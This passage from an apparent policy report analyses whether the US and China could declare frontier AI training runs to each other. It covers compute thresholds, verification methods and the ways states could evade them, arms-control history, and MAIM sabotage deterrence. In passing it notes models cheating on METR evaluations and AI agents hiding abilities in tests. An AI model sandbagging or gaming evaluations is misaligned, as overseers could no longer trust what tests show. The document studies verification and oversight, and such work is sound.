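The clearest sign that Beijing had come to believe a small lead was worth protecting would probably be a sudden end to openness in China. Publishing models wins Chinese companies users and outside help, so Beijing would be giving something up by forbidding it. One company might stop publishing for commercial reasons. But if the government told all the leading companies to stop at the same time, and restricted what their researchers could say or where they could travel, it would be hard to explain any other way.

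## Whether declarations can show a rival's position without giving away its secrets

If Chinese companies stopped publishing their models, Washington would depend much more on what Beijing chose to declare. A useful declaration would tell American officials how far China had got without helping them copy or sabotage its work. Compute is the easiest thing to declare, but it becomes a worse guide to capability every year.

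### What a compute figure tells a rival

Suppose the two governments sign Daley's agreement and set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. At first, Beijing would learn from a declaration that an American laboratory is about to do something that only a few large clusters can do. But suppose better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3 each year, the low end of the range Barnett cites. Three years later, a model that once took 10^26 FLOP would take about 3.7 × 10^24, or about 4.6 × 10^23 if the yearly factor were 6. A laboratory could then train a model as good as the first declared ones with a small fraction of the threshold compute, and would not have to declare it.

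It would also become easier to hide. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 of them for 90 days. Three years later, the same result would take about 1,200 chips at the slower rate of progress and 150 at the faster one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, uses 10,000 H100-equivalents as a scale at which outsiders could detect a hidden facility. The survey notes that this number comes from a single analysis, which did not establish the smallest facility outsiders could find, and that researchers have not studied deliberate concealment enough.

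The governments could lower the threshold every year, but they would first have to agree on how fast algorithms are improving. The laboratories that know most about this have good reason to keep it secret. A lower threshold would also bring more companies under inspection.

Even an up-to-date threshold would miss gains from letting an already declared model reason for longer. Monitors would have to watch the chips that serve customers, as well as those used for training, to detect these gains. A company might also finish a declared training run and keep the model for its own research. Its rival would know how much compute the run used, but not that the model was speeding up work on the next model.

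The figure itself is also hard to check. Because computation uses power, an electricity meter may be a cheap and unobtrusive check, but the operator can change how much electricity a given amount of computation uses. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), an inspector reads a trusted meter outside the chips, while the operator controls the workload, number formats, clock speeds and what the machines do when idle, each of which can alter electricity use in this way. An operator could declare an inefficient job, run it efficiently, and use the spare power for something else. The paper also has to assume that the declared job ran, since a meter cannot confirm that.

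### Declaring what a model can do

States could instead declare test results, but these are hard to interpret even when nobody is trying to mislead. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test on which people can solve every task. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. The lower score is better for comparing Astra with other models, but a worried rival would want to know how well OpenAI can make it perform, and the higher score is probably closer to that.

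METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, produced an even wider range for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its estimates for Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. If time horizons were doubling every four months, going from the lower figure to the higher would take about a year and a half. That is several times the four-month gap between open and closed models that Edwards and Emberson found.

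A state could also make its model underperform on purpose. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026), a theoretical paper, points out that a capable AI agent can hide an ability in such tests, while an agent that lacks the ability cannot necessarily fake it. A supervised test therefore shows a rival only the minimum that a model can do. It might expose a lagging state that exaggerated its model's abilities, which would remove one of the motives for bluffing that Fearon describes, but it would be much less useful against a leader that wanted to seem less advanced than it was.

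The rival would also need to know which model was tested. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that outsiders generally could not verify that a company was serving customers the same model it had evaluated. A treaty could give inspectors better access than customers have, but they would then be handling the model itself, which would be one of the most valuable things to steal.

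### Four problems with watching a rival

The August 2025 AI Frontiers essay on observability describes similar difficulties for spies. It responds to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage. The threat works only if states can see what their rivals are doing, and the essay gives four reasons to doubt that they can.

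Compute, chips and data centres may be poor measures of a rival's progress, because new algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient learning from data could matter just as much. DeepSeek-R1 is some evidence of this. A laboratory might also make a breakthrough and use it before foreign analysts had worked out what had happened. Development is spread across many companies and sites, which makes it hard for any intelligence service to cover. Spying can itself raise tensions, especially if it looks like an attempt to steal the technology.

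Of these problems, a disclosure agreement would help most with the number of companies, because each government would have to collect reports from its own laboratories instead of leaving foreign spies to find those laboratories. Advance notice would help with speed when a breakthrough needed a large training run. Neither the reports nor the notice would make chips a good measure of algorithms.

The essay also claims that American laboratories are easier to spy on than Chinese ones, because the American laboratories have lax security and Chinese companies have close ties to their government. If so, Washington would learn more than Beijing from an equal exchange of declarations. The difference may be smaller than it looks, since leading Chinese companies publish many of their models.

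A state that fears sabotage may also understate its progress, so its rival will want to check its declarations. Whoever checks them will learn more than whether they are accurate.

### The transparency-security trade-off

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that the risk of giving away secrets has prevented many arms control agreements. The usual explanation is that states fear secret cheating, but a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go wherever they liked, which would cost far less than an arms race. Coe and Vaynman think states refuse because the inspectors' government could use what it learned to win a war or an arms race.

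In the model, one state monitors another, which promises not to arm. In each period the monitored state can cheat by running a secret programme, which reduces its payoff by *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If the programme does not succeed, monitoring detects it with probability τ. Payoffs in the next period count for δ times as much as payoffs now, so a lasting peace is worth 1/(1 − δ) to the two states together.

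The transparency condition is that the monitored state has more to lose than to gain by cheating:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W*<sub>armed</sub> − *V*<sub>caught</sub>) − *k*

*S* is the two states' combined gain from the deal compared with its collapse, which is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. The term in square brackets is the chance that the cheating is discovered, either because the programme succeeds or because monitoring detects it. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. *W*<sub>armed</sub> is the value of a conflict to the monitored state once it has armed, and *V*<sub>caught</sub> is what it gets if it is caught before arming.

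The security condition is that peace is worth enough to keep both sides from walking away:

1 + δ*W*<sub>open</sub> − *k* + δ[λ*W*<sub>armed</sub> + (1 − λ)*V*<sub>closed</sub>] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

*W*<sub>open</sub> is the value of a conflict to the monitoring state while it still has access to the other state's facilities. The monitored state could instead expel the inspectors and arm openly, and *V*<sub>closed</sub> is what it gets if that attempt fails. As the inspectors learn more, *W*<sub>open</sub> rises and the condition becomes harder to meet.

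Here is an invented example of how the two conditions interact. Let δ be 0.9, so peace is worth 10. Without a deal the two states race, which is worth 5 to the monitoring state and 2 to the other. Cheating lowers the cheat's payoff by 0.1 per period, has a 20 per cent chance of success, and would make a conflict worth 8 to the cheat. If monitoring gives away no secrets, a deal works if τ is at least 0.20.

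Suppose that access to the other side's facilities would raise the monitoring state's prospects in a race from 5 to 6.5, while the other's stay at 2. The deal is then worth only 1.5 more than its collapse, instead of 3. That leaves less to reward the monitored state for complying, so τ has to be at least 0.66. Reaching that level might take more intrusive inspections, which could reveal still more secrets. If access raised the monitoring state's prospects above about 6.9, no deal would work even if every violation were detected.

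Coe and Vaynman also prove that if monitoring gives away nothing useful, some deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. This is encouraging for AI, where a hidden training run might bring an enormous advantage. Two states could still agree to declare such runs if they could check each other's declarations without learning anything else.

The theory is about limits on weapons, whereas reciprocal warning would set no limit. States could still cheat by failing to declare a training run. Because both would still be paying for the race, the deal would save them less than a limit would, and each would have less to lose if it was caught. But a state that is allowed to train a model of any size openly has less reason to train one in secret. It is hard to say in general which effect is larger.

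### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three sets of negotiations. The first involved Iraq, which suspended its programmes for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons by 1996 but went on obstructing United Nations inspectors. Even with no weapons to hide, Iraq had a reason to obstruct them. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. Inspectors needed to see Saddam's palaces because they were big enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes was also in charge of his personal security.

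Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to places like these, and in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons. A government that kept inspectors out of a data centre because the site also held military secrets might look just as guilty.

Coe and Vaynman go further and claim that without the trade-off, the 2003 Iraq war would have been avoided. That is difficult to establish. They argue that inspectors with unlimited access could have satisfied Washington, and point out that an American-led survey group later carried out such a search at modest cost. But the group worked in an occupied country after Saddam had fallen, and inspections might not have satisfied a government that already wanted him gone.

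Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them and the treaties needed no inspections. Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked, as they had in Germany after the First World War, but Britain did not want them at home because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. It feared, among other things, that if France found out, the French would stop relying on Britain's promise to defend them against Germany. A state whose AI was worse than its allies believed might resist inspection for the same reason.

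Most of the agreements the superpowers signed during the Cold War covered things they could monitor from outside. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks later succeeded. Coe and Vaynman attribute that success to satellites, which could by then count missile silos.

Satellites could not keep track of mobile intermediate-range missiles, so a treaty to eliminate them needed inspections. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors visit any missile site at any time, but dropped the idea when its own officials concluded that they could not accept such visits at American sites. In the second round of talks, American officials suggested access to only one production plant, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile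 decided that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. The two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

Of these cases, this one offers the most hope for AI, because a narrower inspection and a cleverly designed sensor helped make a deal possible. But a banned missile differs physically from a permitted one, whereas the same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work.

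### Why data centres are hard to inspect

Daley draws on Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's explanation of why some technologies are harder to inspect than others. They consider how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is integrated into ordinary industry. Missile silos are large, fixed and plainly military, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of commercial secrets. This is partly why the treaty banning biological weapons still has no standing inspection system, although Daley notes that talks to create one also failed because of disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls.

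AI falls somewhere between the two. A large cluster is fairly easy to find, but the same cluster may run a chatbot, a research project and intelligence analysis. To confirm the size of a training run, a monitor might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected and how busy they have been. The answers could also reveal how fast the country could mobilise its computing power in a crisis and which buildings are used for secret work. Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors who only wanted to count chips might also see the security systems that protect the chips.

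### When better monitoring means better spying

Technology can make inspections less intrusive, but Jane Vaynman argued in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that it can also make agreements harder to reach. A tool that works from outside a country's borders, such as a satellite, generally helps agreements, because states will use it whether or not there is a treaty. For tools that need permission, the effect depends largely on what Vaynman calls demonstrable control, meaning that the inspected state can limit what the tool collects and confirm that the limit holds. A fixed camera allows much more of this control than a human inspector, who can look around and whose memory nobody can check.

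AI also does badly, because although it could analyse monitoring data faster, the inspected state would not know how its rival's systems worked or what they could extract from the data. AI could also help a cheating state fake evidence. Vaynman concluded that AI would make agreements less likely, while small satellites would make them more likely. She was writing in 2021 about AI as a tool for monitoring weapons of all kinds. AI has since become much better at finding patterns in large amounts of data, so her worry about extraction is probably more serious now.

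Daley thinks these problems would make one another worse in an agreement about AI. Suppose American laboratories reported only their total chip use each week. After several months, Chinese analysts might be able to infer from the totals when a laboratory started and stopped its experiments. If they combined the totals with satellite images, power consumption, job advertisements and equipment shipments, they might work out when the next model was due. China could also store the reports and analyse them again years later with better AI.

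To protect its secrets, the United States might offer only monthly totals. Chinese officials would then find it harder to rule out a hidden training run and would ask for more access, which would make the Americans more nervous about spying. Better analysis would help to detect cheating, but it would also let a rival learn more from each report. Daley concludes that technically stronger monitoring can make agreement harder to reach.

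Domestic politics can add to the problem. In early 1963, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Science could not settle the number, because it depended on how much doubt each government would accept. Opponents of a ban pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was possible, but how much it would help a cheat depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents could choose the ones that made cheating look easiest. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise argue that every conceivable way of hiding a training run would be easy, and demand inspections that the other side was bound to refuse.

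No AI agreement of this kind exists, so Daley's feedback loop is a prediction. It is plausible, but the history also shows ways to avoid the loop. The 1963 talks ended with a treaty that left out underground tests, which would have needed inspections. Better satellites made SALT I possible because they worked without Soviet permission. The loop should be most troublesome for facts that outsiders cannot observe, which for AI include most of what happens inside a data centre.

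### Proving compliance without revealing anything else

Optimists reply that better engineering could remove most of the trade-off. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make promises about AI credible without states or companies exposing their secrets. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes the goal as allowing one party to attest to the properties of a training run, the results of capability tests or the amount of computing power in use, without compromising security or proprietary information.

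Nuclear inspectors have done simpler versions of this. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes inspections under New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia. The inspected side opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the contents, so that inspectors could count the warheads without learning about their design. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) reports on a newer system for checking warheads, which researchers have built and tested. Its measuring circuit has no software or digital logic, so there is no program that anyone could secretly alter to record more than it should. This is close to what Vaynman means by demonstrable control, but a data centre runs on software that changes all the time, so it is much harder to keep the measurement that simple.

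One approach is hardware attestation, in which a chip produces a signed record of the work it has done. This works only if both governments trust the chip. Chinese officials might suspect that an American chip was built to spy on them, and American officials might suspect that a Chinese chip was built to falsify its records.

Several groups are therefore trying to do without chips that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes keeping a tamper-evident record of all data entering and leaving a cluster. In *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, the operator's computers connect to the outside only through a device that records sealed fingerprints of the encrypted traffic. The inspector then picks an output at random and asks the operator to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs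 would have produced it. If the permitted computation predicts almost everything that comes out, the operator can smuggle out very little of a hidden job's results.

The operator could still blame small mismatches on the chips, whose arithmetic can vary slightly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) weakens this excuse. It found that an inspector can reproduce the output of modern software for running AI models bit for bit if told certain facts about how the job ran, which is itself a small disclosure.

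A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical method for proving that a claim is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a laboratory could use one to prove that a training run used less than 10^26 FLOP while keeping the model, the data and the method secret.

Existing methods fall short of this in different ways. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts proof time from minutes to milliseconds, but it checks random parts of the computation instead of every step, and it covers only running a finished model. Training involves far more computation, although it can tolerate slower proofs. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a chain of training records that lets an inspector check whether a model learned from a particular piece of data. To check both that some data was used and that other data was not, the inspector needs access to the model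 and its training data, which no laboratory would willingly give to a foreign rival.

Some limits may also remain even with better engineering. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites mathematical results showing that some kinds of computation are hard to check quickly even when nobody needs to keep anything secret.

A system built on a zero-knowledge proof can still leak information outside the proof. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a scheme for checking the answers of commercial AI services, lists what its users can still see, including the length of a model's hidden reasoning, the timing of its responses and when the company updates the model. Customers can already see much of this, and it does them no harm. But a rival state could use the dates of updates to work out how fast a laboratory was progressing, which is the sort of inference that worries Daley.

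For now, practical proposals rely on cruder methods. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) describes equipment that states could quickly add to existing data centres. Its security depends on repeating computations, cross-checking the results and physically guarding the equipment. Zero-knowledge proofs would replace these methods only ["if and when they become viable"]. Faults would also cause false alarms. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, which presents the same system, recommends that the two sides agree beforehand on a series of increasingly revealing steps to establish whether the cause was technical error or malice. An honest state with a faulty machine might therefore have to reveal more secrets to show that it had not cheated.

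The best way to find out how much information a method gives away is to measure it. Daley mentions recent work on minimal disclosure that did this for six narrowly defined verification tasks and found ways to reduce the leakage, which he takes to show that such measurements are possible. Nobody has demonstrated what he calls filterability for a whole agreement, meaning that monitors could separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and that the inspected state could check what they had collected, kept and passed on. A state could make thousands of requests over several years and combine the answers with satellite images and reports from spies. Good results on six separate tasks give little indication of how much it could learn that way.

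Rules for inspectors cannot bind intelligence agencies. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the United States and China each run their own verification effort, building on their intelligence services. This would make cheating harder to hide, but it would also put each side's best spies to work interpreting the other's declarations.

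Even perfect proofs about declared chips would give no information about undeclared ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which lists 28 ways of checking compliance, treats searching for covert projects and verifying how states use their declared chips as separate tasks.

Daley wants the two sides to start testing such methods together before they negotiate a treaty. Scientists from many countries spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI is moving too fast for that and suggests short cycles of tests, perhaps beginning with separate national exercises. Joint work could itself expose secrets, because designing monitors for a chip can require detailed knowledge of how it works. Vaynman observes that states find it easier to agree on equipment that is old and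 well understood. The first joint tests might therefore use chips and models that are a few years out of date, since neither side would much mind revealing their secrets.

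## Whether a state that learns it is behind will attack, race or concede

Suppose Beijing receives a declaration it trusts and learns from it that an American company is a few months from automating its AI research. Chinese officials could sabotage the company's data centres, spend more to catch up, or seek terms on which they could accept second place. The formal model of Emery-Xu and colleagues includes none of these choices.

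### When both sides know the facts and still fight

Fearon's argument about private information implies that states which know each other's strength should usually be able to settle. His second explanation for war applies even when states agree on all the facts. If one is growing stronger, it cannot credibly promise not to use that strength later, so the other may prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning.

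In an invented example, two states are dividing a prize worth 100 this year and another 900 over all later years. They are evenly matched today, but next year one of them, the rising state, would win a war nine times out of ten. A war costs each side 20, and the winner keeps everything from then on. Both governments know these numbers.

Fighting today is worth 480 to each state (half of 1,000, minus 20 in losses from the war). An even split every year would be worth 500 to each, so both prefer the split. But next year the rising state could get 790 by fighting (nine tenths of 900, minus 20), while half of the remaining prize would be worth only 450. It would then demand better terms, whatever it had promised. The other state can foresee this. Even if it took all of this year's prize and the best terms its rival would later accept, it would get only 210 (100 plus 110), so it does better by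 attacking now for 480.

Nobody in this example has made a mistake, so better information would not prevent the war. It could even cause the war, because a government that did not see the shift coming would have been content with the even split. Many historians think German leaders accepted the risk of war in 1914 partly because they expected Russia to become too strong for them within a few years.

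The rising state could avoid the war by agreeing to stay at its present strength, if its rival could check that it had. Reciprocal warning does not provide this option, because each side learns that the balance of power is about to shift but neither agrees to limit how far.

The problem is this severe only when the weaker state cannot close the lead, as in the example, where the shift is permanent. If the weaker state expected to catch up within two months, the two sides would divide nearly all of the later prize on equal terms again, and the weaker state would have little reason to fight.

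Artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important domain, might give its owner such a lead. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Oscar Delaney finds it hard to imagine any American promise that would still bind the United States once it had that lead, because the usual international pressures would no longer work. He suggests that the United States could write into its AI's governing rules that the AI must not help overthrow foreign governments, and must block attempts to build a successor without this rule. However, he doubts that the United States would accept such a tight constraint. China would also have to confirm that the United States was actually using the AI with this rule, which nobody yet knows how to do.

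### How close the rival seems to be

Governments can know about a rival's weapons programme for years without attacking it. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe model a state that can see a rival's nuclear programme only imperfectly. They find that the decision to attack depends more on how close the state thinks the programme is to completion than on whether the programme exists. A government that thinks the bomb is ten years away can wait and bargain, but one that thinks it is a few months away has to decide whether to attack or accept a nuclear-armed rival.

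Each government already knows that the other has an AI programme, so disclosing that would change very little. Disclosing timing is more sensitive. Under Daley's agreement, declaring a training run gives a rival time to prepare, but it also suggests how long the rival has left to stop the run.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect, because a state either has a working bomb or does not. Delaney points out that superintelligence has no such threshold, and that the gap in capability between the two sides matters instead. Analysts in Beijing might agree on every fact in an American declaration and still disagree about how many months China had left to act.

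### A threshold for attacking

A second invented example shows how disclosure can affect the decision to attack. A government fears that its rival is about to win the race. Losing would cause it 100 units of harm. Attacking would cause it 20 units, including the expected retaliation, and would have a 50% chance of stopping the rival.

If *p* is the chance that the rival is about to win, an attack avoids an average loss of 100 × *p* × 0.5, or 50*p*. That is more than the loss of 20 from attacking whenever *p* is above 40 per cent.

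Suppose the government puts *p*, the probability that its rival is about to win, at 30 per cent, and that this estimate is accurate on average. Without disclosure, it never attacks. Under full disclosure, it learns whether the rival is about to win and attacks if so, which raises the chance of an attack from 0 to 30 per cent.

Now suppose the state initially sees a 50 per cent chance that its rival is about to win. Without disclosure it always attacks, even though half the time the rival is not about to win. Under full disclosure it attacks only when the rival is about to win, so the chance of an attack falls from 100 to 50 per cent.

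As AI improves, governments will probably become more suspicious that a rival is close to winning. Once that suspicion passes the threshold, disclosure makes war less likely instead of more likely. To prevent cuts to safety, Emery-Xu and colleagues recommended the opposite order, with openness early and secrecy late, but they relied on a formula that seems to be wrong. If both patterns hold, two governments late in a race might need openness to avoid a war and secrecy to keep their laboratories careful.

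The threshold is what a state would lose by attacking, divided by the loss that an attack would avoid on average. It is very sensitive to the assumptions.

| Assumption | Suspicion needed to justify an attack |
|---|---|
| Original example | 40% |
| Losing costs 200 | 20% |
| Losing costs 40 | An attack is never worthwhile |
| The attack works 80% of the time | 25% |
| The attack works 20% of the time | An attack is never worthwhile |
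| The attack costs 5 | 10% |

If the harm from losing is 200, a government that sees a 30 per cent chance that its rival is about to win is already above the threshold for attacking, so disclosure makes an attack less likely. If secure nuclear weapons keep the harm down to 40, as Fearon's argument about the nuclear revolution suggests they might, even certainty that the rival is about to win does not justify an attack.

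A list of data centres could be dangerous even if it revealed nothing about the rival's progress. If the list raised an attacker's chance of success from 50 to 80 per cent, the threshold for attacking would fall to 25 per cent, and a government that was 30 per cent sure of its suspicions about its rival would attack.

Partial disclosure can also be worse than full disclosure. Suppose a government initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival is about to win, and learns only whether the rival has begun a large training run, which happens half the time. The chance that the rival is about to win is 50 per cent if there is a run and 10 per cent if there isn't. The government attacks whenever its rival declares a run, so it attacks half the time, compared with 30 per cent of the time under full disclosure, and half of its attacks are against a rival that was not about to win.

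These examples omit a lot, including the possibility that suspicions are wrong on average, as American estimates of Soviet missiles were. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival is ahead, and would attack on that suspicion. If the true chance is 10 per cent, full disclosure cuts the chance of an attack from 100 to 10 per cent. Disclosure is much more dangerous when the government underestimates the chance that its rival is ahead.

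The table's biggest omission is the leading state's own behaviour, which could easily matter more than anything the table includes. A leader that expected its declaration to bring an attack might stop its project before the point that would provoke one, so disclosure could prevent both the attack and the dangerous project. The leader might instead hide the project, spread it over more sites or strike first.

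### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power would wait while a rival built a superintelligence. If the rival lost control of it, everyone would be in danger, and if the rival kept control, it could dominate everyone else. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a state that expected this would have less reason to begin. This form of deterrence, which the paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), depends on the leader stopping short of superintelligence.

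Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating attacks on a rival's AI project. Spies would first find out about the project. Insiders could then tamper with its data, or hackers could secretly sabotage the training so that the finished model performed worse than its makers expected. If that failed, a state could openly attack a data centre's power station or the computers that run its cooling, and after that use missiles. The last step is a wider conflict. They think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary.

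Data centres would be hard to protect from attack. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and would bring the cost of a project to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage it during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable.

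Hendrycks and colleagues want transparency because a government that cannot tell a data centre training a superintelligence from one running a chatbot might attack both. Inspections would let it spare the one running the chatbot. They model this on the Open Skies Treaty, under which unarmed aircraft flew over other countries' territory to check for hidden military deployments. They also suggest that an AI could inspect a site and report only whether the site was creating dangerous new models, so that no human inspector saw the code.

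Such inspections benefit a state with an ordinary AI business by lowering its rival's suspicion, but if they reveal a superintelligence project, they give the rival proof that sabotage is justified. This prospect is meant to deter states from starting such projects. In the meantime, the threat of sabotage gives reluctant governments a reason to let inspectors in.

History gives only limited support to the claim that states would carry out the threat, because none of the cases below involves one nuclear power attacking another's laboratories in peacetime to stop a technology. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's enrichment programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. In March 2026 Iran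 bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, but it was already in conflict with the United States.

### Whether the threat could work

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) agrees that states will not accept unrestricted AI development by their rivals, but doubts that MAIM would restrain them. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Among other things, the threatening state needs a line that it can monitor and that its rival must cross to do what is forbidden. It must also convince the rival that it can and will act, and that the damage would outweigh the gain.

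Hendrycks has proposed that rivals should act when thousands of AI systems are doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that this is about as late as anyone could react, and that a state could approach that point in steps each too small to justify an attack. For example, Anthropic's index of how much of its research Claude leads rose steeply over six months, but no particular day stands out as the one on which a rival should have acted.

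MIRI also considers the argument circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to win access to a rival's data centres, but a state can't threaten to respond to what is happening inside them until it knows what that is. It could instead threaten other assets, such as unrelated infrastructure, until the rival gave access, but MIRI thinks states would resist this as blackmail.

Even a well-informed attacker might achieve little. Developers watch a model closely during training and can restore an earlier copy if they find that someone has corrupted it. MIRI notes that Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If sabotage only delays a project, a government that believes world dominance is at stake may tolerate the delay. The attacker would then have to threaten something worse, which makes a wider war more likely.

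The RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a similar problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, they argue that a state loses essentially as much by halting its AI programme as by having it sabotaged, so a state that expects sabotage may as well carry on and hope the attack fails. They also fear that governments will attack too early because of poor intelligence, and call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive".

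Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that trying to dominate everyone else is the coercive act, and that sabotage would be self-defence. They accept that poor intelligence could lead to early attacks, but attribute this danger to the race itself. In their view, a government that knows little about a rival's superintelligence project will be tempted to attack it whether or not anyone has proposed MAIM.

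This answers the complaint about intelligence well and strengthens the case for disclosure. It is less reassuring about MAIM as a policy, because leaders who have publicly promised to sabotage a dangerous project may find it harder to hold back when the evidence is doubtful.

Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to respond. Chan and colleagues' estimates are consistent with this but very uncertain. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has appeared willing to test that threshold.

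But that example concerns an event that everyone would notice. A rival's AI programme could cross a vague line without outsiders knowing, so ambiguity would be more dangerous with AI. To escape the circular problem MIRI describes, Hendrycks and Khoja propose starting with ordinary spying and adding inspections as states come to prefer them to an all-out race. This could work if the spying is good enough at the start.

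They concede more in their reply to Rehman and colleagues. They argue that even if a state kept racing, it would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions to others. They may be right that sabotage would slow a determined state and expose its aims, but this does not show that the threat of sabotage would stop one.

MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can monitor these more easily, and a state that stopped there would be much further from a decisive lead. But everyone would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

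### How likely an attack is

Delaney says three things must happen for MAIM to occur. First, China must expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Second, China must attack and delay American AI by at least six months. Third, the United States must back down instead of risking a world war. He puts the chances at about 70, 60 and 60 per cent, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened, which gives about 25 per cent for all three.

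These are one person's judgements, but the breakdown helps to show that disclosure would mainly affect the first step. Delaney observes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than those in America that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. If American declarations convinced them completely, his first figure would rise from 70 to 100 per cent, but the total would rise only to 36 per cent, because China might still hold back or the United States might refuse to give way. If the declarations instead showed that China was keeping up, and cut the first figure to 30 per cent, the total would fall to about 11 per cent.

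The total also combines very different kinds of attack. Delaney thinks cyberattacks are far more likely than missile strikes, partly because states already carry them out. The Americans seem to have no way to tell whether a Chinese long-range missile in flight is conventional or nuclear, so Washington might respond to a conventional strike on the United States as if it were nuclear. Delaney adds that an attack on American data centres would look much less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

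Russia may be more likely than China to attack if it learns it is behind. It can't compete in AI as China can, so it has less to gain from racing. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country in that position might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. A disclosure agreement between the United States and China could reassure both of them and still alarm Russia, if Russia learned its contents.

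A state's response depends heavily on what its leaders believe about AI. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the factors that might lead a state to fight over AGI. The newsletter Import AI infers from RAND's version of this research that experts who persuade politicians that powerful AI will transform the world may get better policy, but may also make an attack more likely. Published reports on how fast AI is speeding up research could have both effects.

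### Racing, or living with second place

A state that is behind may try to keep up instead of attacking. Delaney thinks China might count on following the United States quickly enough, perhaps by stealing its models, to prevent a decisive gap. A declaration would support this choice if it showed a gap of a few months, but undermine it if the gap were several years. Even with a stolen model, China might not be competitive because it has fewer advanced chips.

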